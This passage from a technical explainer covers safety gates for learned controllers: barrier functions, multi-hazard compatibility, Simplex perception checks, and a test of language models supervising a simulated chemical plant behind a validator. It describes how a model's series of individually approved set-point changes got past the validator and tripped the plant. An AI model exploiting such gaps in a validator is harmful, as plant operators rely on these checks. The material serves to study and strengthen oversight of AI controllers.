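| 35% | Exceeds 6 for a few seconds | Cut to zero | Stays shut |
| 10% | Quickly exceeds 6 | Cut to zero | Opens |

At 10% the heating had reached its lower limit, so the controller could do no more. The relief valve then lowered the pressure, and after it closed, the controller brought the drum back to normal. Engineers had sized the relief valve for complete closure of the vapour outlet, so the valve did not depend on the controller. Garcia describes no runs with a controller without the index, so the tests do not show how much the index contributed.

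Garcia gives the 2015 accident at the ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, as a reason for coordinating the two systems. An emergency system malfunctioned and flammable vapour leaked into the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Garcia puts the cost at more than $2.4 billion and argues that a coordinated controller could have run the plant at reduced capacity until the emergency system was working again. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* simulates the units involved, places them under Safeness Index control, and compares this with other methods for disturbances of several sizes. Such a simulation can show whether a controller would have handled the reconstructed disturbance, but not that it would have prevented the accident, because the real controller would also have needed working sensors and an accurate model of the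 plant while its equipment was failing.

### From model-based control to learned policies

All of this Safeness Index research used model predictive control, not a learned policy. The safety constraint was part of the controller's optimization, so there was no separate gate. To use the index with a learned policy, engineers have to take the constraint out of the controller and apply it to each proposed action.

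The reactor's two ellipses could serve this purpose, with the simpler controller as the fallback. Suppose the temperature is 458 K, the concentration is normal, and a learned policy proposes maximum heating for the next 36 seconds. V₁ is now 208, well within its inner limit of 320. According to the reactor's equations, the proposed heating would raise the temperature to about 487 K, V₁ to about 900 and V₂ to about 12,000. The gate would reject the action because the state would be far outside both ellipses. If the policy instead left the heating at its normal value, the gate would pass the action. The temperature would rise to only 462 K, and V₁ would stay near 205 because the reactor would use up some of A.

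Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, report that researchers have combined reinforcement learning with two kinds of safety certificate. One is the control Lyapunov-barrier function, a single function that is above a fixed level throughout the unsafe region and that the controller can lower in the states outside it. If the plant starts below that level and every action lowers the function, the plant approaches its operating point without entering the unsafe region. *Handling Bounded and Unbounded Unsafe Sets* (2019) uses such functions in model predictive control where the unsafe region is either bounded, such as a particular combination of temperature and concentration, or unbounded, covering everything beyond a limit.

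The other certificate is a control-invariant set, such as the recoverable set. From any state in the set, some allowed action keeps the plant inside it. If engineers can compute such a set, the gate passes an action only when the predicted next state lies inside it. Computing the set is practical for a reactor with two state variables, but a whole plant has too many, which is the same problem that limits Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

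Braniff and Tian see two obstacles to using either method in practice. Both often require a detailed model or a great deal of computation, and the policy may still have to try untested actions while it learns. Their own method avoids starting with random actions:

1. Fit a simple linear model to the plant.
2. Solve the model predictive control problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the states into regions, each with its own linear formula for the action.
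3. Build a neural network that reproduces these formulas exactly.
4. Add further layers whose output is zero at first, so that they do not change the action.
5. Train the added layers on the real, nonlinear process.

The added layers initially output zero because their units come in pairs with opposite weights. If one unit contributes 0.7x and its partner contributes −0.7x, the sum is zero for every x. Training can then change the weights separately. If the first weight becomes 0.72 and the second stays at −0.7, the pair contributes 0.02x.

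Braniff and Tian tested the method on a pendulum and on a simulated chemical reactor with safety constraints. They report that it clearly outperformed deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that starts without such knowledge, and that the difference was largest when safety constraints applied. These results suggest that the method gives training a better starting point, but they don't show that it can act as a gate. The initial network has the guarantees of model predictive control only for the linear model. Once training changes the network, Braniff and Tian claim only "heuristic confidence" that it will do no worse than the controller it started from. A plant that used the method would still need a separate check on the trained policy's actions.

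### What is known of gates in operation

At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have put several reinforcement-learning agents in control of the acid gas removal unit. This unit removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas by washing it with an amine solution, then uses steam to regenerate the solution. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes how the companies introduced the agents:

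1. Yokogawa built a detailed simulator, trained the agents in it, and tested their response to a wide range of disturbances.
2. After the agents had performed reliably in the simulator, engineers introduced them in one part of the unit at a time.
3. They then connected the agents to the plant's existing control system and left its safety functions and interlocks intact.

According to the companies' preliminary figures, the agents cut amine and steam use by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%. Engineer Live cites no independent measurement and does not say how long the comparison lasted. It also repeats, without test results, the claim that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training.

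These precautions correspond to a release decision and an emergency shutdown system. The Engineer Live article describes no run-time gate between them. The control system may well limit the set points that the agents can choose, as is common in industry, but the article doesn't specify any limits or a rule for returning control to the agents.

In 2018, Google's DeepMind laboratory described a system for controlling the cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible cooling settings would affect energy use. The software discards low-confidence options and chooses the settings predicted to use the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints. The local control system checks these settings against its own constraints before applying them. Operators can take over at any time, and conventional control rules serve as the fallback.

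The second check is valuable because it runs on a different system from the neural networks, so an error in the networks does not disable it. It may amount to a safety certificate, depending on the constraints, which the description does not give in full. Limits on individual settings do not prove that the building can recover from every combination of permitted settings. However, a data centre has a simpler fallback than a reactor, since it can usually increase the cooling by using more electricity.

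### A language model behind a validator

Alhazmi tested a general-purpose language model as a controller for situations outside a plant's normal range. The model supervises a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, while the basic control loops continue to run. It was not trained on this plant. It receives a summary of the measurements, alarms and trends, and can try out an action in a simulator before proposing it.

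The model cannot move valves directly. It can change nine set points within limits, switch on either of two protective control functions that engineers built in advance, start one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. A separate program, the validator, checks each proposal:

1. Reject it if it falls outside the permitted ranges, changes a set point too far or too soon, or exceeds the total number of actions allowed.
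2. For set-point changes and protective functions, simulate the next six hours with the proposed action and without it.
3. Reject the action if it would trip the plant when doing nothing would not, if it would bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or if it would reduce an already small safety margin further than doing nothing would.
4. After a rejection, give the reasons and allow one revised proposal.

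The test covered 13 scenarios, each run with three sets of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 hours each. In 15 episodes a disturbance would trip the plant under basic control, in another 15 no intervention was needed, and in nine the plant had to change its product grade. The reference controller is a conventional design with both protective functions switched on from the start.

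| Controller above the basic loops | Episodes within all hard limits |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 39 |
| Conventional reference controller | 39 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 |
| The same model without the validator | 39 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 |

The language model did much better than basic control but no better than the conventional controller. A fixed table of alarm responses also kept the plant within its limits in all 15 dangerous episodes. Switching on the existing protective functions was enough to solve these problems, so the test provides little evidence about emergencies that engineers have not prepared a response for. The model's advantage was in diagnosis. It named the correct cause at some point in all 15 episodes, while the table did so in two. The model was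 more cautious than the reference controller and fed about 19% less reactant in those episodes, which would reduce production.

The experiment cannot show that the validator improves safety, because the best model succeeded without it. With the validator in place, the six-hour simulation rejected none of that model's proposals, and the simpler checks rejected three. In the run without a validator, the model's original proposals in those three cases did no harm.

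The validator also failed to stop the three trips that occurred with the other configurations. In one, GLM-5.2 mistook a harmless disturbance for a compound fault and made a series of changes, each of which passed the validator, that emptied a vessel after 16.5 hours. The validator simulates six hours without the actual disturbance and compares one action at a time with doing nothing. If the simulation predicts a trip both with and without an action, the action can still pass the trip test.

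A safety certificate requires more than this comparison. Engineers could simulate taking each proposed action and then switching to the reference controller, and allow the action only if that controller brought the plant to a state where the plant could remain. This would apply model predictive shielding to a whole plant, although the result would still depend on how well the simulator accounts for the disturbance.

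## Several hazards at once

Most machines must stay within several limits, and engineers often build a separate barrier function for each. Each function has a proof that some available action avoids one hazard, but these proofs do not show that a single action can avoid all of them.

### A cart with a follower

Suppose the cart is again 4 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. The wall barrier has a value of 1.75 m and, with γ = 1, requires braking of at least 0.83 m/s². A second vehicle is 1 m behind the cart and travelling at 4 m/s. It brakes at b = 1 m/s² whenever it is faster than the cart.

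Let g be the gap between them and r the speed at which it closes, here 1 m/s. If the cart coasts, the follower matches its speed after one second, and by then the gap has shrunk by r²/(2b) = 0.5 m. The gap that remains can serve as a rear barrier:

h_rear = g − r²/(2b) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 m

The gap changes at the rate −r, and r changes at the rate −b − u. The terms without u cancel, which leaves ḣ_rear = ru/b. The barrier condition then becomes

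u ≥ −γb·h_rear/r = −0.5 m/s²

so the cart may brake at no more than 0.5 m/s². Each barrier is valid by itself, because full braking always satisfies the wall condition and coasting always satisfies the rear one. Both barriers are positive, and so is their minimum, but no action satisfies both conditions.

Changing γ doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 2, the two conditions are compatible, since the wall condition allows accelerations up to +0.33 m/s² and the rear condition allows braking up to 1 m/s². But a collision is already unavoidable, because the follower is 5 m from the wall and needs 8 m to stop. If the cart brakes fully, the follower hits it after 0.73 seconds at a relative speed of 1.7 m/s. If the cart coasts, it hits the wall at 3 m/s. The gate would have had to slow the cart earlier, while the follower still had room to slow down behind it. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude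 that tuning parameters cannot fully resolve conflicts between barriers.

The same problem can occur with fixed obstacles. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives the example of an object heading into a corner between two slanted walls. The object has to accelerate backwards and down as hard as it can to avoid the upper wall, but backwards and up to avoid the lower one, so the two barriers require vertical accelerations in opposite directions.

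### Folding the barriers into one number

Designers often combine several barriers into one so that the filter has only one condition to enforce. They may take the smallest barrier, a weighted sum, or a smooth approximation of the minimum, which is the formula that SAFTER uses:

h_ρ = −(1/ρ) ln Σ e^(−ρhⱼ)

A larger ρ brings it closer to the true minimum. The table shows each method applied to the cart and its follower, with γ = 1 and a proposed acceleration of +1 m/s² from the policy.

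| Measure | Value | What the filter requires | Does +1 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate barriers | 1.75 m and 0.5 m | Braking of at least 0.83 and at most 0.5 m/s² | No, and nor does any other action |
| Minimum | 0.5 m | Braking of at most 0.5 m/s² | Yes |
| Smooth minimum, ρ = 1 | 0.25 m | Acceleration of at least 0.95 m/s² | Yes |
| Equally weighted average | 1.13 m | Braking of at least 1.5 m/s² | No |

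All three combined measures are positive and leave the filter some action to choose, so none of them reveals that the cart is trapped.

The minimum depends only on the smallest barrier. Here the rear barrier is smallest at first, so the filter lets the cart accelerate towards the wall. After 0.23 seconds the wall barrier becomes smaller, and the filter suddenly requires braking of 1.58 m/s². Braking makes the rear barrier fall faster than the wall barrier, so the rear barrier soon becomes smaller again and the filter lets the cart accelerate. The filter therefore chatters between allowing acceleration and requiring braking. The minimum has a kink wherever two barriers are equal, so it has no single slope there from which to calculate ḣ. A safety proof at the kink needs an action that satisfies the conditions for all the tied barriers.

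The smooth minimum removes the kink because its rate of change is a weighted average of the barriers' rates, with the most weight on the smallest barrier. In the example, the rear barrier has 78% of the weight. Accelerating raises the rear barrier enough to outweigh the fall in the wall barrier, so the filter requires acceleration. The smooth minimum also excludes some states that satisfy every barrier, because it is lower than the true minimum. Where k barriers are equal and smallest, the gap is at least (ln k)/ρ, which is 0.69 m for two barriers and ρ = 1.

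In a weighted sum, a large margin for one hazard can offset a violation of another. Weighted scores for release decisions have the same weakness. At 2 m from the wall and 3 m/s, the cart can't stop in time, and its wall barrier is −0.25 m. If the follower is 5 m behind at the same speed, the rear barrier is 5 m, so the average is about +2.4 m despite the wall violation.

The Safeness Index is also a weighted sum, but its terms measure danger and cannot be negative, so they cannot offset each other. If the flash drum's index is below 6, each of its two terms is also below 6. But the index can reject a combination of two deviations when each would be acceptable alone. A pressure of 10.4 bar contributes 4.8 and a temperature rise of 1.5 °C contributes 3.6, for a total of 8.4, which is above 6. Rejecting the combination is useful if the two deviations make each other more dangerous, but needlessly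 cautious if they don't.

### Testing the minimum and its approximation

In *Exact-Safe MPPI*, Coker and Cui (2026) compared these methods on a simulated vehicle. The vehicle's planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), simulates many sampled action sequences and gives the better-scoring ones more weight in the next plan. A barrier filter corrects the actions during these simulations and again before the vehicle carries them out. Coker and Cui's own filter enforces the conditions for every barrier whose value is within a set tolerance of the smallest.

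One experiment sent the vehicle through a gap between two obstacles. In the middle of the gap, the two barriers are equal, so the smooth minimum is lower than the true minimum by (ln 2)/ρ. If this difference exceeds the margin, the filter treats the gap as closed. For one pair of circular obstacles, the margin was 0.606. With ρ = 1 the difference is 0.693, which closes the gap, while ρ = 2 halves the difference and leaves the gap open. In 1,050 runs for which this calculation predicted a closed gap, the vehicle never got through and nearly always stopped. Sampling more plans wouldn't help, because the filter removes every path through the gap. The vehicle never collided, so the approximation reduced performance here but did not make the vehicle less safe.

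In another experiment, the vehicle faced nine constraints. The researchers ran each version of the filter with four goals and 100 random seeds per goal.

| Filter | Recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Smooth minimum, ρ = 5, 20 or 50 | 0 at each setting |
| Smooth minimum, ρ = 200 | 34 |
| Smooth minimum, ρ = 1,000 | 53 |
| Smallest barrier only | Some, with more chattering (no count given) |
| All barriers close to the smallest | 0 |

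Coker and Cui attribute the failures at high ρ to numerical error, because the smooth minimum becomes hard to evaluate accurately where barriers are nearly equal. With ρ = 1,000 and two barriers, a difference of 0.005 between their values puts more than 99% of the weight on the smaller one. The filter then behaves much like one that enforces only the smallest barrier, which may also have contributed to the failures.

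The smooth minimum was as safe as the exact method at the three lower settings. The exact method's advantage is that it doesn't require choosing between a low ρ, which can close gaps, and a high ρ, which can fail numerically. The researchers had to reconstruct the map from a figure in an earlier paper, so their results are not directly comparable with that paper's.

The exact method does not resolve the conflict between the cart and its follower. With a tolerance of 1.25 m or more, the filter would apply both barriers' conditions, but it can relax either condition while that condition's barrier is above zero. It would therefore return an action that violates at least one of the original conditions, and a collision would still follow.

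### When barriers are compatible

Barriers are compatible if, at every state in the region of interest, at least one action within the actuator limits satisfies all their conditions. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, measure this at each state with

c(x) = the largest, over all allowed actions, of the smallest amount by which any condition holds

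If c is negative, no action satisfies every condition. When the cart's conditions are written as limits on acceleration, the best compromise is −0.67 m/s². This misses both limits by 0.17 m/s², so c = −0.17.

Their algorithm checks compatibility before the plant runs:

1. Divide the region into cubes and calculate c at the centre of each.
2. If c is negative anywhere, report that the barriers are incompatible.
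3. If c is positive, use bounds on how fast the conditions change to work out how far around the centre the same action remains valid.
4. If that distance doesn't cover the cube, divide the rest of it into smaller cubes and repeat.

The algorithm is guaranteed to finish if the barriers are compatible with some margin. However, the number of cubes grows rapidly with the number of state variables, as it does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which checking only the corners of a region proves compatibility throughout it.

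Designers can also prevent some conflicts by designing each barrier as if the actuators were weaker than they are, as Breeden and Panagou do. Suppose a vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction, but each barrier may rely on only 1.41 m/s². If two barriers require 1.41 m/s² in perpendicular directions, the combined acceleration is about 2 m/s², which the vehicle can deliver. This works only if the barriers don't require opposing actions, as the wall and the follower do. For the remaining conflicts, an iterative algorithm removes states from the certified set until all the conditions can hold at once.

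Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, build barriers that are compatible by construction. Their method keeps each of several outputs, such as height and tilt, between a lower and an upper limit. It applies to nonlinear plants that have as many outputs as inputs and whose inputs enter the dynamics linearly. When each output is differentiated until an input appears, the inputs must also be able to set the resulting derivatives independently.

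In the proof, the two barrier conditions for each output y restrict the input-controlled part of its motion to an interval of width α(y_max − y_min), where α is a positive constant. This interval is never empty because y_max is greater than y_min. The inputs can steer the outputs independently, so the filter can choose a point in every interval at once. With a suitable weighting of the corrections, the action also has an explicit formula, so the filter needs no optimization software.

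The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone has two inputs, total thrust and turning moment, so they had to limit its tilt as well as its height to obtain two outputs. The method also requires a tilt of less than 90 degrees, because at 90 degrees thrust cannot control the drone's height.

A cart between two fixed walls fits this description, with one input and one output, but the cart with a follower does not, because it has one input and two outputs (the distance to the wall and the gap behind). *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies problems like this, in which several barriers place different limits on the same direction of action. The method of Cohen and colleagues also assumes unlimited actuators, so it could require more braking than the cart can deliver, even between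 two fixed walls.

### Acting before the conflict

If engineers cannot prove compatibility in advance, the gate can monitor it during operation. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, calculate the same quantity c at each step and use it to change the proposed action early:

1. Calculate the action an ordinary barrier filter would choose and the action that maximizes c.
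2. Form nine candidates, from the first action to the second in equal steps.
3. Predict c half a second ahead for each candidate.
4. Choose the candidate closest to the ordinary action whose predicted c reaches a set threshold, or the one with the highest c if none does.
5. Pass that choice through the ordinary filter.

In one simulation, four drones had to stay at least 10 m apart and within 850 m of their assigned communication partners while one drone flew to a ship. In all 20 runs of a demanding version, the ordinary filter ran out of admissible actions after about 32 seconds. The drones had not yet broken any limit, since the critical communication distance was only about 830 m. The modified filter began to intervene one to two seconds earlier and completed all 20 runs. In an easier version, the modified filter never changed the ordinary filter's action.

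Looking one step ahead does not guarantee a feasible action at later steps. The 20 runs were also small variations on one scenario without disturbances, and the researchers did not test other thresholds for that task. For the cart and its follower, the method could help only before the follower ran out of stopping distance.

### Relaxing or ranking the constraints

Engineers can let a barrier filter violate its conditions at a penalty, as with the predictive filter. If the filter penalizes violations of both conditions equally, the cart brakes at about 0.7 m/s² and satisfies neither. The size of each penalty determines which safety limit is broken, often without anyone explicitly choosing it. Coker and Cui use a safer form in which the permitted relaxation shrinks to zero as a barrier reaches zero. This preserves the proof only if the barriers are compatible at their boundaries.

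Ranking the constraints makes the choice explicit. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) enforces them in order from lowest to highest priority. At each step it makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies the current constraint, even if this breaks an earlier one. If the policy proposes +1 m/s², the cart brakes at 0.83 m/s² when the wall has priority and at 0.5 m/s² when the follower does.

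The order can be partial, with some constraints unranked relative to each other. The network then learns to choose among the permitted orders or to mix their results. The guarantee for unranked constraints assumes that correcting the action for one does not violate another, so it does not cover conflicts between them. The correction formula also omits actuator limits.

Wong and colleagues compared their method with networks that enforce all constraints together. In 100 trials, a simulated robot with noisy observations had to pass three obstacles. In the table, a negative margin means that the robot entered an obstacle.

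| Method | Trials in which the filter always had an action | Smallest margin | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierNet, no relaxation | 44% | −44.0 | 7.8 |
| BarrierNet, relaxed | 83% | −0.00002 | 14.1 |
| DFBNet, no relaxation | 78% | −80.8 | 19.4 |
| DFBNet, relaxed | 100% | 0.14 | 15.4 |
| PoSafeNet, one order | 100% | 0.00 | 11.0 |
| PoSafeNet, mixed orders | 100% | 1.63 | 12.4 |

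PoSafeNet and the relaxed version of DFBNet both avoided the obstacles, but PoSafeNet got closer to the goal. The three obstacles had equal priority, so this test shows a benefit of enforcing constraints in sequence, not of ranking them. In a simulated driving task that ranked collision avoidance above lane keeping, PoSafeNet had no collisions but spent 20% of the time outside its lane with mixed orders and 37% with a single order. The researchers describe its safety in this task as empirical because the constraints may not meet the conditions of the proof.

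The designer has to supply the order, which is only partly a technical decision. For a robot arm, the researchers gave the joint limits priority over avoiding obstacles, which protects the machine but would be the wrong order if the obstacle were a person. For the cart, the order determines whether the people in the cart or those in the follower bear more of the risk. The people accountable for the plant's safety should therefore approve the order before the system runs, with advice from those who could be harmed. Wong and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn the order from data, but someone would still have to review and accept the result.

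### When one number is sound

Engineers can certify safety against several hazards with a single number if they combine the constraints before computing the certificate. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, they can define the margin as the smaller of the distance to the wall and the gap behind the cart. The value function V then gives the best margin that one sequence of actions can achieve against both hazards. Computing V separately for each hazard and then taking the minimum can give a higher number, because each calculation may assume a different sequence, such as full braking to avoid the wall and coasting to preserve the gap behind.

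A backup manoeuvre also works. Suppose the cart coasts until the follower has slowed to its speed, and then both brake at 1 m/s². Let h be the smallest distance to the wall or gap to the follower during this manoeuvre. From 8 m at 3 m/s, with the follower as before, the cart coasts for 3 m and brakes for 4.5 m. It stops 0.5 m from the wall with the follower 0.5 m behind, so h = 0.5 m. From 4 m, the same manoeuvre would end 3.5 m beyond the wall, so h = −3.5 m, which means this manoeuvre cannot save the cart. Where h is positive, the manoeuvre avoids both hazards, so the gate always has an action that keeps h from falling.

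*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) combines the sets certified by barriers based on backup manoeuvres. If the plant can remain inside each set without breaking any constraint, the union of the sets is also safe, because the plant can stay in whichever set it is in. The barrier for the union is the maximum of the individual barriers. However, the overlap of two sets that each account for only one hazard may not be safe, because staying in one may require leaving the other. In simulations of a spacecraft with weak thrusters, the combined region was much larger than the one from a standard barrier. The paper's filter still needs a compatibility condition to pass smoothly between the sets.

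A joint certificate is harder to maintain than separate barriers. If engineers add a third hazard, they have to recompute V or recheck the backup manoeuvre. With separate barriers, they can add one more condition to the filter, but must then check that all the conditions are still compatible.

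## What a safety number leaves out

A joint certificate covers every hazard its designer modeled, but the gate still compares a single number with a threshold. That number can be positive and correctly calculated while the plant is heading for harm that the number does not measure. Even when the number covers the right hazard, people can easily read too much into its size.

### The size of h

A certificate's proof concerns only the sign of h, not its size. Doubling or cubing h leaves the set h ≥ 0 unchanged. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) treats any continuously differentiable function as a candidate barrier if it is zero or positive on the safe set and negative everywhere else. The cart at 4 m and 3 m/s has h = 1.75, but doubling h would give it 3.5 and cubing h would give it about 5.4.

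Rescaling h can still change which actions the gate permits. Doubling h has no effect, because it doubles both sides of the barrier condition. Cubing h turns the condition into 3h²ḣ ≥ −γh³. Inside the set this simplifies to ḣ ≥ −(γ/3)h, so the same γ makes the gate three times as strict. At h = 0, where the cart has to brake, both sides of the cubed condition are zero, so the gate permits any action.

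Keeping h in metres does not make equal values equally safe. The table compares two states of the cart with the same h.

| | 4 m away at 3 m/s | 2 m away at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| h | 1.75 m | 1.75 m |
| Time until h reaches zero under full acceleration | 0.27 s | 0.56 s |
| Time until h reaches zero when coasting | 0.58 s | 1.75 s |
| Braking needed to stop at the wall | 1.13 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |
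| Impact speed if the cart coasts into the wall | 3 m/s | 1 m/s |

If both carts coast, the faster one has a third as long before it needs full braking to stop in time. If they brake now, it needs 56% of its full braking, while the slower one needs 13%, so worn brakes are more likely to make the faster cart crash. Its crash would also release nine times the energy. A team that ranked near misses by their lowest safety value, h, would rank the two states equally.

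The remedy is to calculate time, likelihood and severity separately. Time is the easiest, because dividing h by a moving cart's speed gives the number of seconds it can coast before it must brake fully, and leaves the certified set unchanged. Likelihood and severity cannot be recovered from h. Likelihood requires data on how often the brakes weaken or the track slopes, and severity requires a model of the impact.

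### Sensors that drift

The gate calculates h from sensor readings, and the margins described earlier cover measurement errors only up to a stated bound. A drifting sensor eventually exceeds that bound. Suppose the cart's distance sensor overstates the distance to the wall by another 1 cm with every hour of use. After ten hours, the error has used up an allowance of 0.1 m. After 100 hours, the error is 1 m, so the gate calculates h = 1 m when the cart has only just enough room to stop.

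A simulation at the Swedish research institute RISE shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reported on it in November 2026. AI agents supervised a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill. They were supposed to diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false values. The timber was damaged, no alarm sounded, and none of the AI models that RISE tested identified the fault.

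A control loop can hide a sensor error. Suppose a kiln should dry timber to 12% moisture, but its sensor has drifted and reads three points too high. The controller keeps drying until the reading is 12%, when the true moisture is 9%. The display then shows the target value, so an alarm on that reading won't sound.

The agents in the RISE test were supervisors, not reinforcement-learned policies behind a gate, and the article does not name the models or give the number of runs. The result therefore provides no failure rate for gates, but the same drift would have misled a gate that relied on that sensor.

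RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, including what each sensor measures, where it is, its unit and its plausible range. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The descriptions would help an agent interpret an odd reading, but they would not be enough to detect a drift that stays within the plausible range, which takes a second source of information.

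For a kiln, that source could be a thermal camera. RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln* describes a project that installed one to measure moisture in the timber stacks. According to IVA's *New Technology for Smarter Timber Drying*, sawmills often control drying with limited information about the timber's actual moisture, so the camera would be useful even where no sensor has failed.

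Two sensors help most if the gate uses the more pessimistic reading. Suppose the cart has two distance sensors, each accurate to 0.1 m when working properly. If the gate uses the smaller distance, it overestimates the true distance by at most 0.1 m as long as one sensor works, however far the other drifts upwards. A sensor that drifts downwards only makes the cart stop too early. When the readings differ by more than 0.2 m, at least one sensor is faulty, and the gate can raise an alarm. This fails if both sensors drift together, as two identical instruments in the same hot, dusty kiln might.

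### A Simplex gate for perception

Software that interprets sensor data can also fail while the sensors work perfectly. In a self-driving car, the learned network may miss an obstacle that is plainly visible in its data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that applies the Simplex idea to this problem. A simple geometric detector checks laser scanner data alongside the network, and the car brakes if the detector finds a critical obstacle that the network missed.

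The geometric detector comes with a guarantee. It always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. This sets a maximum safe speed. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.9 m high within 40 m, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in that distance from 25 m/s, ignoring delays. For an obstacle 0.3 m high, the distance is 10 m and the speed 13 m/s.

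Perception Simplex often brakes for obstacles that are not in the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce this by letting the safety layer use the lane markings detected by the learned network. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. They prove that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed information is independent of the obstacle detector it helps to check. This rules out information from an earlier processing step that feeds the detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its check.

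The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, running each setting ten times. To simulate the learned driver failing to detect an obstacle, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 100% | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0% | 10% |
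| With lane information | 0% | 70% |

Neither safety design got the car to the end of a route with an obstacle in the lane, because each run ended once the car had braked to a halt. In a separate simulator, the safety layer passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could change the car's route, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection is wrong too, using lane information adds risk. Suppose both detectors have failed and a fault has a 50% chance of spreading at each link. The paper's formulas then give a 75% chance of system failure without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex, and 62.5% with lane information. In the tests, one network produced both detections from the same sensor data, so they could plausibly fail together.

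Bansal and colleagues also assume that obstacles stand still and that no sensor fails, so their design would not have caught the fault in the kiln. Protecting against both kinds of error takes a second sensor and a second way of interpreting the data.

### Harm that accumulates

Some harm builds up while the plant passes every instantaneous check. Metal parts fatigue under repeated loads that are harmless individually, product degrades the longer it stays hot, and workers accumulate exposure to noise or vibration.

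Suppose a reactor's product degrades above 80 °C and is ruined once the excess temperature multiplied by time reaches 60 degree-minutes. A gate that only keeps the temperature below 90 °C allows the reactor to stay at 85 °C indefinitely, even though 12 minutes at that temperature ruins the product. Lowering the limit to 80 °C would prevent this but would also forbid brief, harmless peaks.

The repair is to add the dose so far, z, to the state. It grows at the rate e, the number of degrees above 80. The gate must also allow for the dose that the product will receive while the reactor cools. If the reactor can cool by at most c degrees per minute, a suitable barrier is

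h = 60 − z − e²/(2c)

This is the cart's stopping-distance formula, with the remaining dose in place of distance, the excess temperature in place of speed, and the cooling rate in place of braking. With c = 2, cooling from 85 °C adds 6.25 degree-minutes, so the gate has to start cooling after 10 minutes and 45 seconds. Cooling from 90 °C adds 25 degree-minutes, so the gate has to start cooling after three and a half minutes.

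Fatigue works the same way. If a part survives 10,000 cycles at a given load, each cycle uses up one ten-thousandth of its life, and z is the sum of these fractions. Unlike temperature, fatigue does not recover, so the software must keep z when the machine restarts and reset it only when someone replaces the part. Adding z also increases the computation needed for grid methods such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

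The corresponding idea in reinforcement learning is to add the remaining safety budget to what the policy observes. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested two training methods of this kind, Sauté and Simmer. Late in training, Sauté kept over 99% of runs within the budget in simulated tasks where a robot had to follow a circle, but only 56–58% in tasks where it had to reach goals among hazards. A policy that observes its remaining budget can learn to use it carefully, but only a gate can stop the policy from exceeding it.

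### Rare severe runs

Safe reinforcement learning usually limits the average cost of violations per run, and very different policies can have the same average. Suppose the limit is 25. One policy incurs a cost of 20 in every run. Another incurs none in 99 runs out of 100 and 2,000 in the other one. Both average 20, so both meet the limit, but the average over the worst 1% of runs is 20 for the first policy and 2,000 for the second.

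Estimating such an average directly is difficult during training, since severe runs are rare and the policy keeps changing. SteinGate, published in July 2026, instead compares the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. It gates updates to the policy, not actions:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the total cost of each run.
2. Divide each cost by the limit, and count anything above 1 as 1.
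3. Measure how far these values depart from the reference.
4. Calculate U = (risk under the reference) + λ × (departure from it), where λ determines how strict the test is.
5. If U is within the risk limit, update the policy to earn more reward. Otherwise, update it only to reduce cost.

The departure has two parts. The first penalizes a policy for having fewer zero-cost runs than the reference or more runs that reach the limit. If the reference has 50% of runs at zero and 1% at the limit, and the policy has 40% and 4%, this part is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. The second part compares the costs between zero and the limit using the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which can be computed from just the observed costs and the slope of the reference's log-density, without a statistical model of the worst runs.

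Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with other methods on simulated navigation tasks, using six training runs each. CPO limits the average cost, and SteinGate uses its update rule. EVO fits a statistical model to the highest costs. The table shows two tasks for a simulated car. Each return is an average over only the runs that met the limit.

| Method | Goal task: runs within limit | Goal task: return | Circle task: runs within limit | Circle task: return |
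|---|---|---|---|---|
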